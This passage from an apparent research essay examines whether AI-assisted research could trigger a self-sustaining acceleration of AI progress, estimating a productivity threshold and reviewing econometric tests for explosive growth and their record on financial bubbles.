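The data are not enough to show which version is right. There are 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, and no direct figures for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training computing power in every laboratory and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The level wouldn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but if the ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. The assumption also puts the same figures for training computing power on both sides of the second regression, so the near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Another estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power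 in 2024 for work other than final training runs.

Even mild complementarity has large effects. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson notes that a standard formula with σ of about 0.83 implies that unlimited, superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive for raw computing power, but less so for near-frontier experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model the bottleneck but acknowledges that it could be strong.

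### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues need only the present value of h, not the whole formula for combining labour and chips, so they fill in the other two terms and ask how large h would have to be.

The calculation of the returns to research uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Growth in research effort is the average growth in staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending. These weights assume that a laboratory minimises its costs, and so spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. If an input takes 30 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more of it adds 0.3 per cent to effort. The actual shares are unknown, but staff and chips both grow roughly threefold a year, so any split between them gives the same average. Dividing the log growth in efficiency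 by the log growth in effort gives returns of ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

For k, they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the logarithm of training computing power, which is about 6.5. Doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because both let a laboratory train as if it had twice the chips. Because ECI is already a logarithmic kind of scale, h becomes the proportional gain in research effort per extra point, and the condition is

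1 × h × 6.5 > 1, so h > 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would be above the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

This number depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute. They can't measure that rate directly, so most infer it from the gains in capability that growth in computing power doesn't explain. The table below uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year and k at 6.5. The tenfold figure is from Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

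| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

The threshold therefore ranges from 42 per cent to 7 per cent, depending on which published estimate is used. The broader estimates seem more relevant, since AI can help with every stage of development. But using them requires a broader measure of effort that includes what laboratories spend on data for the later stages, and nobody has a good series for that. If this broader measure grew fivefold a year, the tenfold estimate would imply returns of 1.43 and a threshold of 11 per cent.

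### The 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with the growth in uplift since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers assume no uplift at the start of the period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. If uplift grew evenly, it rose by (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent, per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

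Several corrections lower the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to 4 per cent. The reported figure also covers only people's own work, whereas research effort includes computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of training costs, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the estimate falls to about 3 per cent per point, below every threshold in the table.

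A strong reason to think the 9 per cent may be too low for the present is that it is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the latest point. If the fourfold gain was real and one of its two doublings came with the last four points, the current value of h would be ln 2/4 ≈ 0.17, just above the threshold, though the average would still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect h to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

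They also suggest a way to estimate h without relying on self-reported productivity. An AI system becomes more useful if it gains an ECI point, or if it runs for longer or in more copies. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more computing power for running the system. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives h. At a share of 10 per cent, h is between 1.5 and 3 per cent. For h to reach 15 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. The method makes strong assumptions about how the inputs combine, and the underlying studies are out of date, but the results cast some doubt on the 9 per cent figure.

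Some evidence suggests that buying more AI labour currently yields little. Cunningham and colleagues at METR had AI agents try to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster, a task on which people also compete. Human contributors' time cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up. The agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This was one task, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer.

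The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over the whole period, but this conclusion is much less certain for the most recent models.

### When steady-path arithmetic breaks down

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives the true returns to research only while progress is steady, and progress would stop being steady if the loop took hold. Suppose that λ and s are both 0.5 in some field, so the true returns are 1, and that effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. AI agents then arrive, and effort starts growing ninefold a year. Efficiency responds with a lag and grows only fourfold in the first year. An analyst who divides the growth rates gets ln 4/ln 9 ≈ 0.63 and concludes that the threshold is 24 per cent per ECI point, when it is still 15. The loop therefore looks further from the threshold than it is, at a time when it is strengthening.

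Counting only staff and experiments as inputs produces the opposite error, because AI's contribution to progress then looks like high returns to human research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents accounted for just 5 per cent of research spending while growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling each year, the returns would fall from 1 to 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21 per cent.

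Another problem is that inputs and outputs grow together. In the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are equivalent to about three independent observations for estimating λ and s separately. The ratio λ/(1 − s) is easier to estimate, and it is enough if labour can replace experiments. If it can't, the threshold depends on s alone, which these data can't estimate precisely.

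Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort affected American productivity, and could not reject the possibility that it had no effect (p = 0.13). There are other strong reasons to believe that research matters, but the test shows that two smooth upward trends reveal little about cause and effect. The link was statistically significant for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but developers may have run more tests because progress looked promising, in which case the estimate partly reflects the effect of progress on effort.

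Finally, some algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training computing power, and capability is T multiplied by the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 400. The conventional method divides capability by computing power and so attributes a doubling to algorithms, although the better algorithms would have added nothing without the extra chips. Estimates from a period of rapid growth in chips could therefore greatly overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of them.

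Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose estimates for small and large models appear in the table above, found that real progress has been biased towards large scale. Cunningham and colleagues accept this but suggest that laboratories expecting ever more chips had strong reason to look for methods that exploit them, whereas researchers with a fixed supply might look for, and find, improvements that work at small scale.

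### What laboratories could publish

AI companies could reduce much of this uncertainty with figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic progress. They also ask for research spending over time, divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Total spending would also help if the companies supplied their own price index, because chip prices fall quickly while wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues would also like staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

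Other gaps require experiments. Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. To measure h, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers to a newer or an older model and compare what they achieve.

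## How statistical tests for explosive growth work

The estimates in the previous section need figures on staff, chips and spending that laboratories rarely publish. To detect bubbles in asset prices, economists have developed tests that need only one series of measurements. These tests compare a series with its own past to see whether its deviations grow. An analyst could run them on time horizons, benchmark scores or algorithmic efficiency, though they suit prices better.

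### A series that depends on its own past

An autoregression is an equation that predicts a series from its own earlier values. The simplest version is

y_t = μ + ρ · y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here y_t is the value in period t, μ is a constant and ε_t is a random shock. The coefficient ρ determines how much of a shock carries over from one period to the next. Suppose a shock lifts the series by 10 points. If ρ is 0.9, 9 of those points remain after one period and about 3.5 after ten, so the shock fades. If ρ is exactly one, all 10 points remain permanently, and the series has a unit root. If ρ is 1.1, the 10 points grow to 11 after one period and about 26 after ten, and the series has an explosive root.

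When ρ equals one, the series gains μ per period on average, and μ is called the drift. If y is the logarithm of some quantity, a constant drift means steady exponential growth, so a technology that doubles every year has a unit root with drift and is not explosive. A test on raw numbers would find an explosive root in any steady exponential growth. For example, a savings account that grows by 5 per cent a period follows y_t = 1.05 · y_{t−1}, where y is the balance. A test for a rising growth rate therefore has to use logarithms.

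### The right-tailed Dickey–Fuller test

The statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller devised the standard test for a unit root in the 1970s. Subtracting y_{t−1} from both sides of the autoregression gives

Δy_t = μ + β · y_{t−1} + ε_t

where Δy_t is the change since the last period and β equals ρ − 1. A positive β means that the series rises faster the higher it already is. The analyst estimates β by least squares and divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic. Most users of the test look for a very negative t-statistic, as evidence that deviations fade. To test for explosive growth they look for a large positive one, in the right tail of the distribution. Most versions also include a few past changes in the regression, to absorb short-lived momentum.

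The choice of terms in the regression can affect the test's result. In *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2014) recommend keeping the constant μ, because omitting it can make ordinary growth look explosive. They advise against adding a time trend, because a trend combined with an explosive root produces paths they consider unrealistic.

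The critical value, above which the analyst rejects the unit root, depends on the drift. If there is no drift, the estimate of β falls below zero by chance more often than above it, so even a small positive t-statistic is unusual. If the drift is strong, the t-statistic follows the standard normal distribution in large samples, with a 5 per cent critical value of 1.64. An analyst who assumes no drift will therefore too often call a steadily growing series explosive.

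### Searching over windows

A series can be calm for years and turn explosive only near the end, or it can explode and then crash. In a test on the full sample, a crash looks like a return to normal. In 1991 the economist George Evans used simulated data to show that such a test has little power to detect bubbles that burst from time to time. Phillips, Wu and Yu responded in 2011 with a test that repeats the Dickey–Fuller regression on longer and longer stretches of the data:

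1. Run the regression on an initial window of observations.
2. Add the next observation and run it again, and continue until the window covers the whole sample.
3. Keep the largest t-statistic. This is the sup statistic ("sup" is short for supremum, roughly the maximum).
4. Compare it with a critical value obtained by simulation.

The last step is to simulate thousands of series that have a unit root and no explosive phase, run the same search on each, and record the largest t-statistic. The 5 per cent critical value is the number that only one in twenty of these maxima exceeds. Searching more windows makes a large maximum more likely to arise by chance, so the critical value rises. In Phillips and colleagues' simulations with negligible drift, the critical value was 1.20 when the first window covered 40 per cent of the sample and 1.54 when it covered 10 per cent. With strong drift, the values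 were 2.62 and 2.92.

Expanding windows always include the beginning of the sample, so an earlier crash or a long calm stretch can hide a later explosive phase. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, deal with this by letting the start of the window move too. Their generalised sup test computes a t-statistic for every pair of start and end dates that leaves enough observations, and takes the largest.

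Each regression needs a minimum number of observations. Skrobotov's 2022 review, *Testing for explosive bubbles*, gives the minimum window for the 2015 test as a fraction of the sample, 0.01 + 1.8/√T, where T is the number of observations. For 40 observations this is 0.01 + 1.8/6.32 ≈ 0.295, or about 12 observations. If the data are quarterly, the sample covers ten years and the test can't produce any result until three years have passed. With this minimum, the original test runs 29 regressions and the generalised test runs 435. The shortest regressions estimate a constant and a slope from only 11 changes, so a couple of unusual quarters can decide the outcome.

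If the test rejects the unit root, the analyst can date the episode. In the original procedure, the episode starts on the first date when the Dickey–Fuller statistic for the window ending on that date rises above its critical value, and it ends when the statistic falls back below. The generalised procedure applies the same rule to the largest statistic among all windows that end on a given date. Both procedures use only data up to the date being tested, so an analyst can run them in real time.

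These dates may be unreliable. *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test* (Monschang and Wilfling, 2021) compared two real-time dating procedures on simulated data. The one that usually dated true episodes more accurately also frequently reported episodes that did not exist. On real data, the dates from both procedures changed with how often the series was sampled. This sensitivity is a problem for AI, where capability rises with each model release and the choice between monthly, quarterly and release-by-release data is somewhat arbitrary.

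### An example with three invented series

Suppose an analyst has three series, each with eleven quarterly readings of the logarithm of some measure of AI capability, which give ten quarterly changes. In all three, the first six changes are 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2 points. The last four are 1, 3, 2 and 2 in the steady series, 4 each quarter in the stepped series, and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the accelerating series. The table below gives the Dickey–Fuller t-statistic for each expanding window.

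| Changes in the window | Steady | Stepped | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| First 7 | −1.29 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| First 8 | −0.41 | 1.24 | 0.97 |
| First 9 | −0.37 | 1.88 | 2.16 |
| All 10 | −0.33 | 2.35 | 3.59 |

In the bottom right cell, for example, dividing the estimated slope of 0.170 by its standard error of 0.047 gives a t-statistic of about 3.6. The sup statistic is the largest number in each column. The large-sample critical values, 1.20 for negligible drift and 2.62 for strong drift, are only a rough guide here, and a real analysis would simulate new ones for eleven observations. The sup statistic for the steady series is below both values, as it should be for steady exponential growth, and the one for the accelerating series is above both.

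The growth rate of the stepped series changed once and has been constant since, yet its statistic is well above 1.20. The higher critical value prevents a false positive for now, but if the series gained another 4 points next quarter, the statistic would reach 2.70 and exceed that value too. Sollis (2016), in *Fixed and Recursive Right-Tailed Dickey–Fuller Tests in the Presence of a Break*, found that a single change in drift can make both full-sample and recursive tests report explosive growth in a series that has a unit root throughout. One possible remedy is to estimate the date of the change first and allow for it, though with so few observations that estimate would be unreliable.

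Moving windows make the accelerating series stand out more. If the window still ends in the last quarter but leaves out the first four changes, the t-statistic rises from 3.6 to 8.2, because the calm quarters no longer dilute the acceleration. But the higher figure is based on only six changes, and t-statistics vary widely in samples that small, so the correct critical value would also be higher.

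The largest statistics for windows ending in each of the last four quarters are −0.03, 1.78, 3.29 and 8.22. The critical value is 2.62, so the dating procedure puts the start of the episode in the third of these quarters. Even in a series this clean, that is two quarters after growth began to rise.

### Tests for a change of slope

Structural-break tests look for a date when a model's coefficients changed. The model can be as simple as a constant growth rate, and the tests make no assumption about whether growth depends on the level already reached.

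In a Chow test, the analyst picks a possible break date in advance, then fits one growth rate to the whole sample and separate growth rates before and after that date. The test measures how much the split reduces the sum of squared errors. For the stepped series, one average growth rate leaves a sum of 13.6, and separate averages for the first six and last four changes leave 4. The test statistic is (13.6 − 4)/(4/8) = 19.2, above the 5 per cent critical value of about 5.3. For the accelerating series, the split reduces the sum from 24 to 9 and the statistic is 13.3, so the test finds a break in both series.

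Usually nobody knows the date of a break, and there may be more than one. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that searches for the set of break dates that gives the smallest total squared error, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. If the growth rate rises continuously over a long series, this method would tend to approximate the rise as several sudden increases.

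CUSUM tests, named after "cumulative sum", are designed for monitoring. They add up a model's forecast errors and raise an alarm when the total strays too far from zero. If the forecast for the invented series is 2 points a quarter, the errors in the stepped series add up to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those in the accelerating series to 1, 3, 6 and 10. After three quarters the totals are identical. (The full test also scales each error by its expected size.)

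A break is therefore good evidence that growth has changed, but not that growth is self-reinforcing. It may instead reflect a shift in an otherwise stable trend. *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* applied tests of this kind to the postwar output of seven industrial countries. For Japan, the results suggested that output fluctuated around a trend that had shifted, which requires neither a unit root nor an explosive root.

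Comparing how well the models fit can separate a step from an acceleration in the stepped series, where the break model leaves squared errors of 4 and the Dickey–Fuller regression leaves 8. In the accelerating series, the squared errors are nearly equal, at 9.0 for the break model and 9.2 for the Dickey–Fuller regression, so four quarters of visibly rising growth are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

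*Testing for Speculative Bubbles in Stock Markets* (Homm and Breitung, 2010) combined the two approaches. Its version of the Chow test fixes β at zero up to some date, leaves it free afterwards and tries all possible dates. In simulations where a series switched once from a random walk (a unit root without drift) to explosive growth, this test had the highest power of the methods compared and reliably estimated the date of the switch. It seems like the right test for a feedback loop that starts once and doesn't crash.

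Phillips and colleagues, citing the same simulations, answer that Chow-type tests work best in hindsight, on a complete sample, while the recursive tests are better for early detection. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022) adds that the sup test was much better than recursive versions of the break tests at finding bubbles that collapse periodically. Harvey, Leybourne and Sollis (2015), in *Recursive right-tailed unit root tests for an explosive asset price bubble*, found that the ranking of two such recursive tests depends on where in the sample the explosive phase lies and whether it ends in a collapse. They suggest combining the two tests, since analysts rarely know this beforehand. For AI, though, analysts roughly know both, because they are looking for a recent explosive phase that is still under way.

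### Power and false positives in short samples

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an explosive phase when there is one. Phillips and colleagues simulated series that follow a random walk with a small drift for 60 per cent of the sample, turn explosive for the next 10 per cent, then partly collapse and return to normal. The table gives the power of the sup test at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

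| Observations | Explosive phase | Coefficient ρ during it | Power, critical value for negligible drift | Power, critical value for strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 periods | 1.06 | 51% | 13% |
| 200 | 20 periods | 1.04 | 57% | 21% |
| 400 | 40 periods | 1.03 | 73% | 44% |

The last column is the relevant one for technology, because analysts need the higher critical value to avoid mistaking steady growth for explosive growth. With that value and 100 observations, the test detects about one explosive phase in eight. The smallest window in these simulations had 40 observations, as many as the entire quarterly series in the example above.

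Longer or faster explosive phases are much easier to detect. With 200 observations and the higher critical value, power rises from 21 to 78 per cent if the phase lasts 40 periods instead of 20. It rises to 69 per cent if the phase lasts 20 periods but the coefficient is 1.07. But a warning is least needed in these cases. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold would be harder to detect than any case in the table. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.14, extra gains grew by about 8 per cent a year, or a quarterly coefficient of only 1.02.

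The tests control false positives better, provided the analyst makes the right assumptions. When the assumed drift matched the simulated one, the actual false-positive rate was between 4.2 and 5.2 per cent. When the real drift was of intermediate strength and the critical value assumed a strong one, the rate fell as low as 0.3 per cent, but the test missed more cases of explosive growth. Another common rule for choosing how many past changes to include raised the rate to between 11 and 13 per cent. According to Skrobotov's review, shocks whose effects die out very slowly can also lead the standard sup test to report explosive growth too often.

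Researchers can also make the opposite error and assume that drift is negligible when it isn't. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023) argue that many financial series have a drift too strong to neglect, so critical values that neglect it lead researchers to reject the unit root too often. The choice of critical value can decide the result. For the Nasdaq share index, Phillips and colleagues obtained a statistic of 2.56, which is above one critical value, 1.54, but below the other, 2.92. They dismissed the higher value because the model behind it implies an average return of 100 per cent, which is absurd for a stock market. Such a rate is not absurd for AI, since algorithmic efficiency that triples every year grows by 1.10 a year in logarithms, or 110 per cent on the same scale.

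### What carries over to a technology series

If an analyst has enough data, takes logarithms, allows for drift and still finds an explosive root, the growth rate has probably risen. But the test gives little information about the shape of the curve. An explosive root in logarithms means the growth rate is multiplied by the same factor every period, while on the way to a finite-time singularity that factor keeps increasing. The table compares the yearly growth rates from the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.2 to those from an explosive root with the same first two growth rates.

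| Years | Steady exponential growth | Explosive root | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.32 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.97 | 9.17 |

The singularity in this example comes after about four and a half years. The series with an explosive root is growing extremely fast by then, but it is finite at every date. The two series are hard to tell apart for the first two years, and a significant test result can't tell us the date of a singularity.

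The accelerating series in the worked example has neither shape. Its growth rises by one point each quarter, so the factor shrinks from 1.33 to 1.25 to 1.2. The test still flags it because the regression fits a straight line to the changes plotted against the levels, and almost any sustained upward bend gives that line a positive slope.

Tests on a single series also cannot identify what causes explosive growth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI shares are in a bubble, describes this as the main limitation of the sup tests, because explosive prices may reflect explosive fundamentals, especially in young technologies.

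 For a share, the fundamentals are the profits that investors can expect. For AI capability, the counterparts are research staff, chips and money.

A partial remedy is to test the drivers as well. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of the European market for carbon permits, ran the generalised test on the permit price and on the main factors that influence it. An analyst of AI could do the same with the growth of research staff, computing power and spending. If progress turned explosive while all of these kept growing steadily, extra inputs would be a poor explanation. If the inputs turned explosive too, they could account for the acceleration, although they might be growing faster because better AI attracts more investment.

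Some studies of house and share prices subtract an estimate of the fundamental value, then test what remains. To do the same for AI, an analyst would have to know how much progress a given increase in staff and chips produces, but published estimates of those returns range from below one to above one. Explosive growth in the remainder could come from AI's contribution to research, a new training method or an error in the estimated returns.

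## What these tests found, and mistook, in financial markets

Economists have applied tests for explosive growth mostly to share prices. Some price series go back more than a century, and a crash can sometimes show roughly whether a signal was right.

### The Nasdaq in the 1990s

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Phillips, Wu and Yu applied their sup test to the Nasdaq share index in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011) and dated the start of explosive growth to mid-1995, well over a year before Greenspan's remark. An analyst could have raised the alarm at the time if the method had existed.

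It isn't clear how anyone should have acted on that alarm. The Nasdaq rose almost fourfold between Greenspan's speech and its peak in March 2000. It then lost more than three quarters of its value, but its low in October 2002 was still above its June 1995 level, before adjusting for inflation. The signal correctly detected that growth had sped up, but this didn't show that shares were too expensive in 1995.

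Later papers dated the same boom with other versions of the test. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) used a version that allows for changing volatility. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the generalised test, which moves both ends of the window. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) applied both the original and the generalised test to a broader index, the S&P 500, measured relative to dividends.

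| Study | Index | Test | Explosive periods in the 1990s boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Nasdaq | Original | June 1995 to September 2000 |
| Sarkar and Wells | Nasdaq | Volatility-robust | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Nasdaq | Generalised | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 |
| Phillips and colleagues | S&P 500 | Original | July 1997 to August 2001 |
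| Phillips and colleagues | S&P 500 | Generalised | July 1995 to August 2001 |

All of them find the boom, but they date the start of its main episode anywhere from April 1995 to November 1999. That is a very large disagreement for an early-warning system, even though this is one of the best-documented booms in history.

### American shares since 1871

The S&P 500 study covers 1,680 months, from January 1871 to December 2010. Its generalised sup statistic is 4.21, above the 1 per cent critical value of 3.31, which is strong evidence of at least one explosive phase. The table shows the episodes after 1900 that lasted at least six months.

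| Period flagged | Direction of prices | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1907 to February 1908 | Falling | The flagged period was itself a banking panic |
| August 1917 to April 1918 | Falling | The flagged period was itself a crash |
| November 1928 to September 1929 | Rising | Crash of 1929 |
| September 1954 to April 1956 | Rising | No collapse |
| July to December 1974 | Falling | The flagged period was itself a crash |
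| March 1986 to September 1987 | Rising | Crash of October 1987 |
| July 1995 to August 2001 | Rising until 2000 | Collapse of technology shares |
| October 2008 to April 2009 | Falling | The flagged period was itself a crash |

Half of these signals came while prices were falling. An explosive root makes deviations grow in either direction, so an accelerating decline satisfies the test just as a boom does. Three of the four booms ended in a crash. After the fourth, shares fell in 1957 but stayed above their level at the start of the signal.

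The record of three out of four rests on very few cases, and Phillips and colleagues knew which crises they hoped to find. Their dating rule also compares each month's statistic with a critical value that it would exceed by chance 5 per cent of the time. With a smallest window of 36 months, the rule would flag about 80 months even if the index had never been explosive. The episodes in the table cover 152 months, including 74 from the 1990s boom, so some of the shorter episodes could easily be noise. In simulations of series with exactly one bubble, the generalised test reported about 1.2 bubbles on average when it found any.

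The original sup test makes the opposite mistake. In the same 140 years, it found only two explosive periods, a few months in 1879–80 and the 1990s boom, and missed 1929.

### Changing volatility

The sup test's usual critical values assume that random shocks have the same typical size throughout the sample, but in share prices that size varies. Studies of stock indices have found that the variance of returns is about ten times as large in some periods as in others, which makes the typical shock about three times as large.

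In *Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility*, Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2015) simulated unit-root series with no explosive phase, but with shocks that grew larger partway through. When the typical shock grew sixfold, the original sup test falsely detected explosive growth in about 70 per cent of the series, compared with a nominal rate of 5 per cent. The timing of the increase hardly mattered. A steady rise to the same level produced false positives in more than 40 per cent of the series. A fall in volatility had almost no effect.

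A likely reason is that after a long calm stretch, two or three large shocks in the same direction look like a deviation that feeds on itself. The test searches over all end dates, so one of its windows will end just after those shocks.

Harvey and colleagues propose the wild bootstrap as a remedy, which builds critical values from the series' own pattern of volatility. Suppose the recorded changes are 1, −1, 2, 8 and −6. The analyst multiplies each by a separate random number from a standard normal distribution. If the draws are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, −0.9 and 1.1, the new changes are 0.5, 1.2, 0.6, −7.2 and −6.6. Their running total is an artificial series with a calm start and a turbulent end but no explosive root. The analyst makes thousands of such series, runs the sup test on each, and reports explosive growth only if the real statistic exceeds 95 per cent of the artificial ones.

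In simulations with 200 observations, the bootstrap brought the false-positive rate close to 5 per cent. It also detected about as many true explosive phases as the ordinary test would with the correct critical value, which an analyst would not know in practice. But that critical value is higher when volatility has risen, so explosive phases are harder to detect than in a series with constant volatility. No adjustment restores the lost power without a trade-off, though *Testing explosive bubbles with time-varying volatility* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2018) found that a weighted version of the regression can have substantially more power than the standard one.

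Results on real prices depend heavily on which test is used. Harvey and colleagues tested the prices of two kinds of crude oil, three precious metals, aluminium and copper from 2000 to 2013, a period that includes the financial crisis.

| Data | Commodities flagged by the standard test | Commodities flagged by the wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 168 observations | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 (copper) |
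| Weekly, 731 observations | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 (Brent oil, silver, copper) |

These counts use a 5 per cent threshold. At 10 per cent the bootstrap flags all seven weekly series, so "no bubble" would be too strong a conclusion for the series it doesn't flag at 5 per cent. The standard test had made weak or moderate evidence look overwhelming.

### Choices the analyst makes

Critical values for the sup test allow for the search over windows, but they can't allow for everything else an analyst tries, including less obvious choices such as how many past changes to include in the regression. Phillips and colleagues simulated series with a unit root, negligible drift and no explosive phase. The table gives the generalised test's false-positive rate on these series at a nominal 5 per cent, with a smallest window of 40 observations throughout.

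| Observations | No past changes | Always three | Chosen by an information criterion | Chosen by significance tests, up to twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 37.8% |
| 200 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 55.7% |
| 400 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 13.1% | 79.0% |

The procedure in the last column is careful by the standards of many textbooks, but it fails because it fits up to twelve extra terms to windows as short as 40 observations, and longer samples contain more such windows. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend a small, fixed number of extra terms.

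The result also depends on where the sample starts. On an artificial series of 400 months with several bubbles, the original sup test gave 0.71, below even the 10 per cent critical value of 1.19. Without the first 200 months, it gave 1.39, above the 5 per cent critical value of 1.30. The generalised test gave 8.59, far above its 1 per cent critical value of 2.71, because it covers all the starting points.

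Searching more windows raises the critical value, so adding data can make an earlier boom lose its significance. Chen and colleagues obtained a statistic of 2.199 for the Nasdaq between 1975 and 2005, just above the 5 per cent critical value of 2.175. When they extended the data to 2025, the statistic stayed the same because the strongest window was still the one in the 1990s, but the additional windows raised the critical value to 2.239. The 1990s boom was no longer significant at 5 per cent, and the signal of May 1996 disappeared.

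Researchers also test many shares at once, which makes at least one false positive more likely. Share prices move together, so false positives tend to occur in groups and can seem to confirm each other.

### Prices that are explosive for good reason

A share price can also accelerate because the company's prospects really are improving. Chen and colleagues show how this happens with a new technology that raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. Investors see it coming, so the price already includes the discounted value of the extra growth:

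T_t = δ_{t+1} + ρ · δ_{t+2} + ρ² · δ_{t+3} + …

Here δ is the extra dividend growth in each period and ρ, slightly below one, is the discount factor. Until the technology starts to raise dividends, T grows by a factor of 1/ρ each period because the gains are one period closer. In the standard theory, a speculative bubble is expected to grow by the same factor, so no test that uses only the price can tell the two apart during that stretch, however long the sample.

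Chen and colleagues simulated such economies without a bubble, using values typical of postwar American shares. At a nominal 5 per cent significance level, the generalised test indicated explosive growth in 93 per cent of samples when they used prices with a linear trend removed, and in 100 per cent when they used the ratio of prices to dividends. Subtracting the true technology component brought the rate back to its nominal level.

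In practice nobody knows the true component, so the researchers estimate it from productivity, investment in information technology and patents, using years they assume to be free of bubbles. They then test the rest of the price. For the Nasdaq in the 1990s, the test finds explosive behaviour only from December 1999 to March 2000, and its statistic of 1.952 is just above the 10 per cent critical value of 1.918. The result disappears if they estimate the relationship on 1975–1988 or 1975–1992 instead of 1975–1990.

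A deeper problem with this kind of adjustment is that a bubble can raise the estimate of fundamental value. A share boom lets technology companies raise money cheaply, so they invest more and file more patents. Suppose a bubble adds 10 points to prices, and the extra investment it causes raises estimated fundamental value by 4. The adjustment then leaves only 6 points of the bubble to test. If the test still detects explosive growth, the finding is robust to this problem, but if it detects none, the adjustment may have removed the bubble along with the fundamentals.

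### AI-related shares

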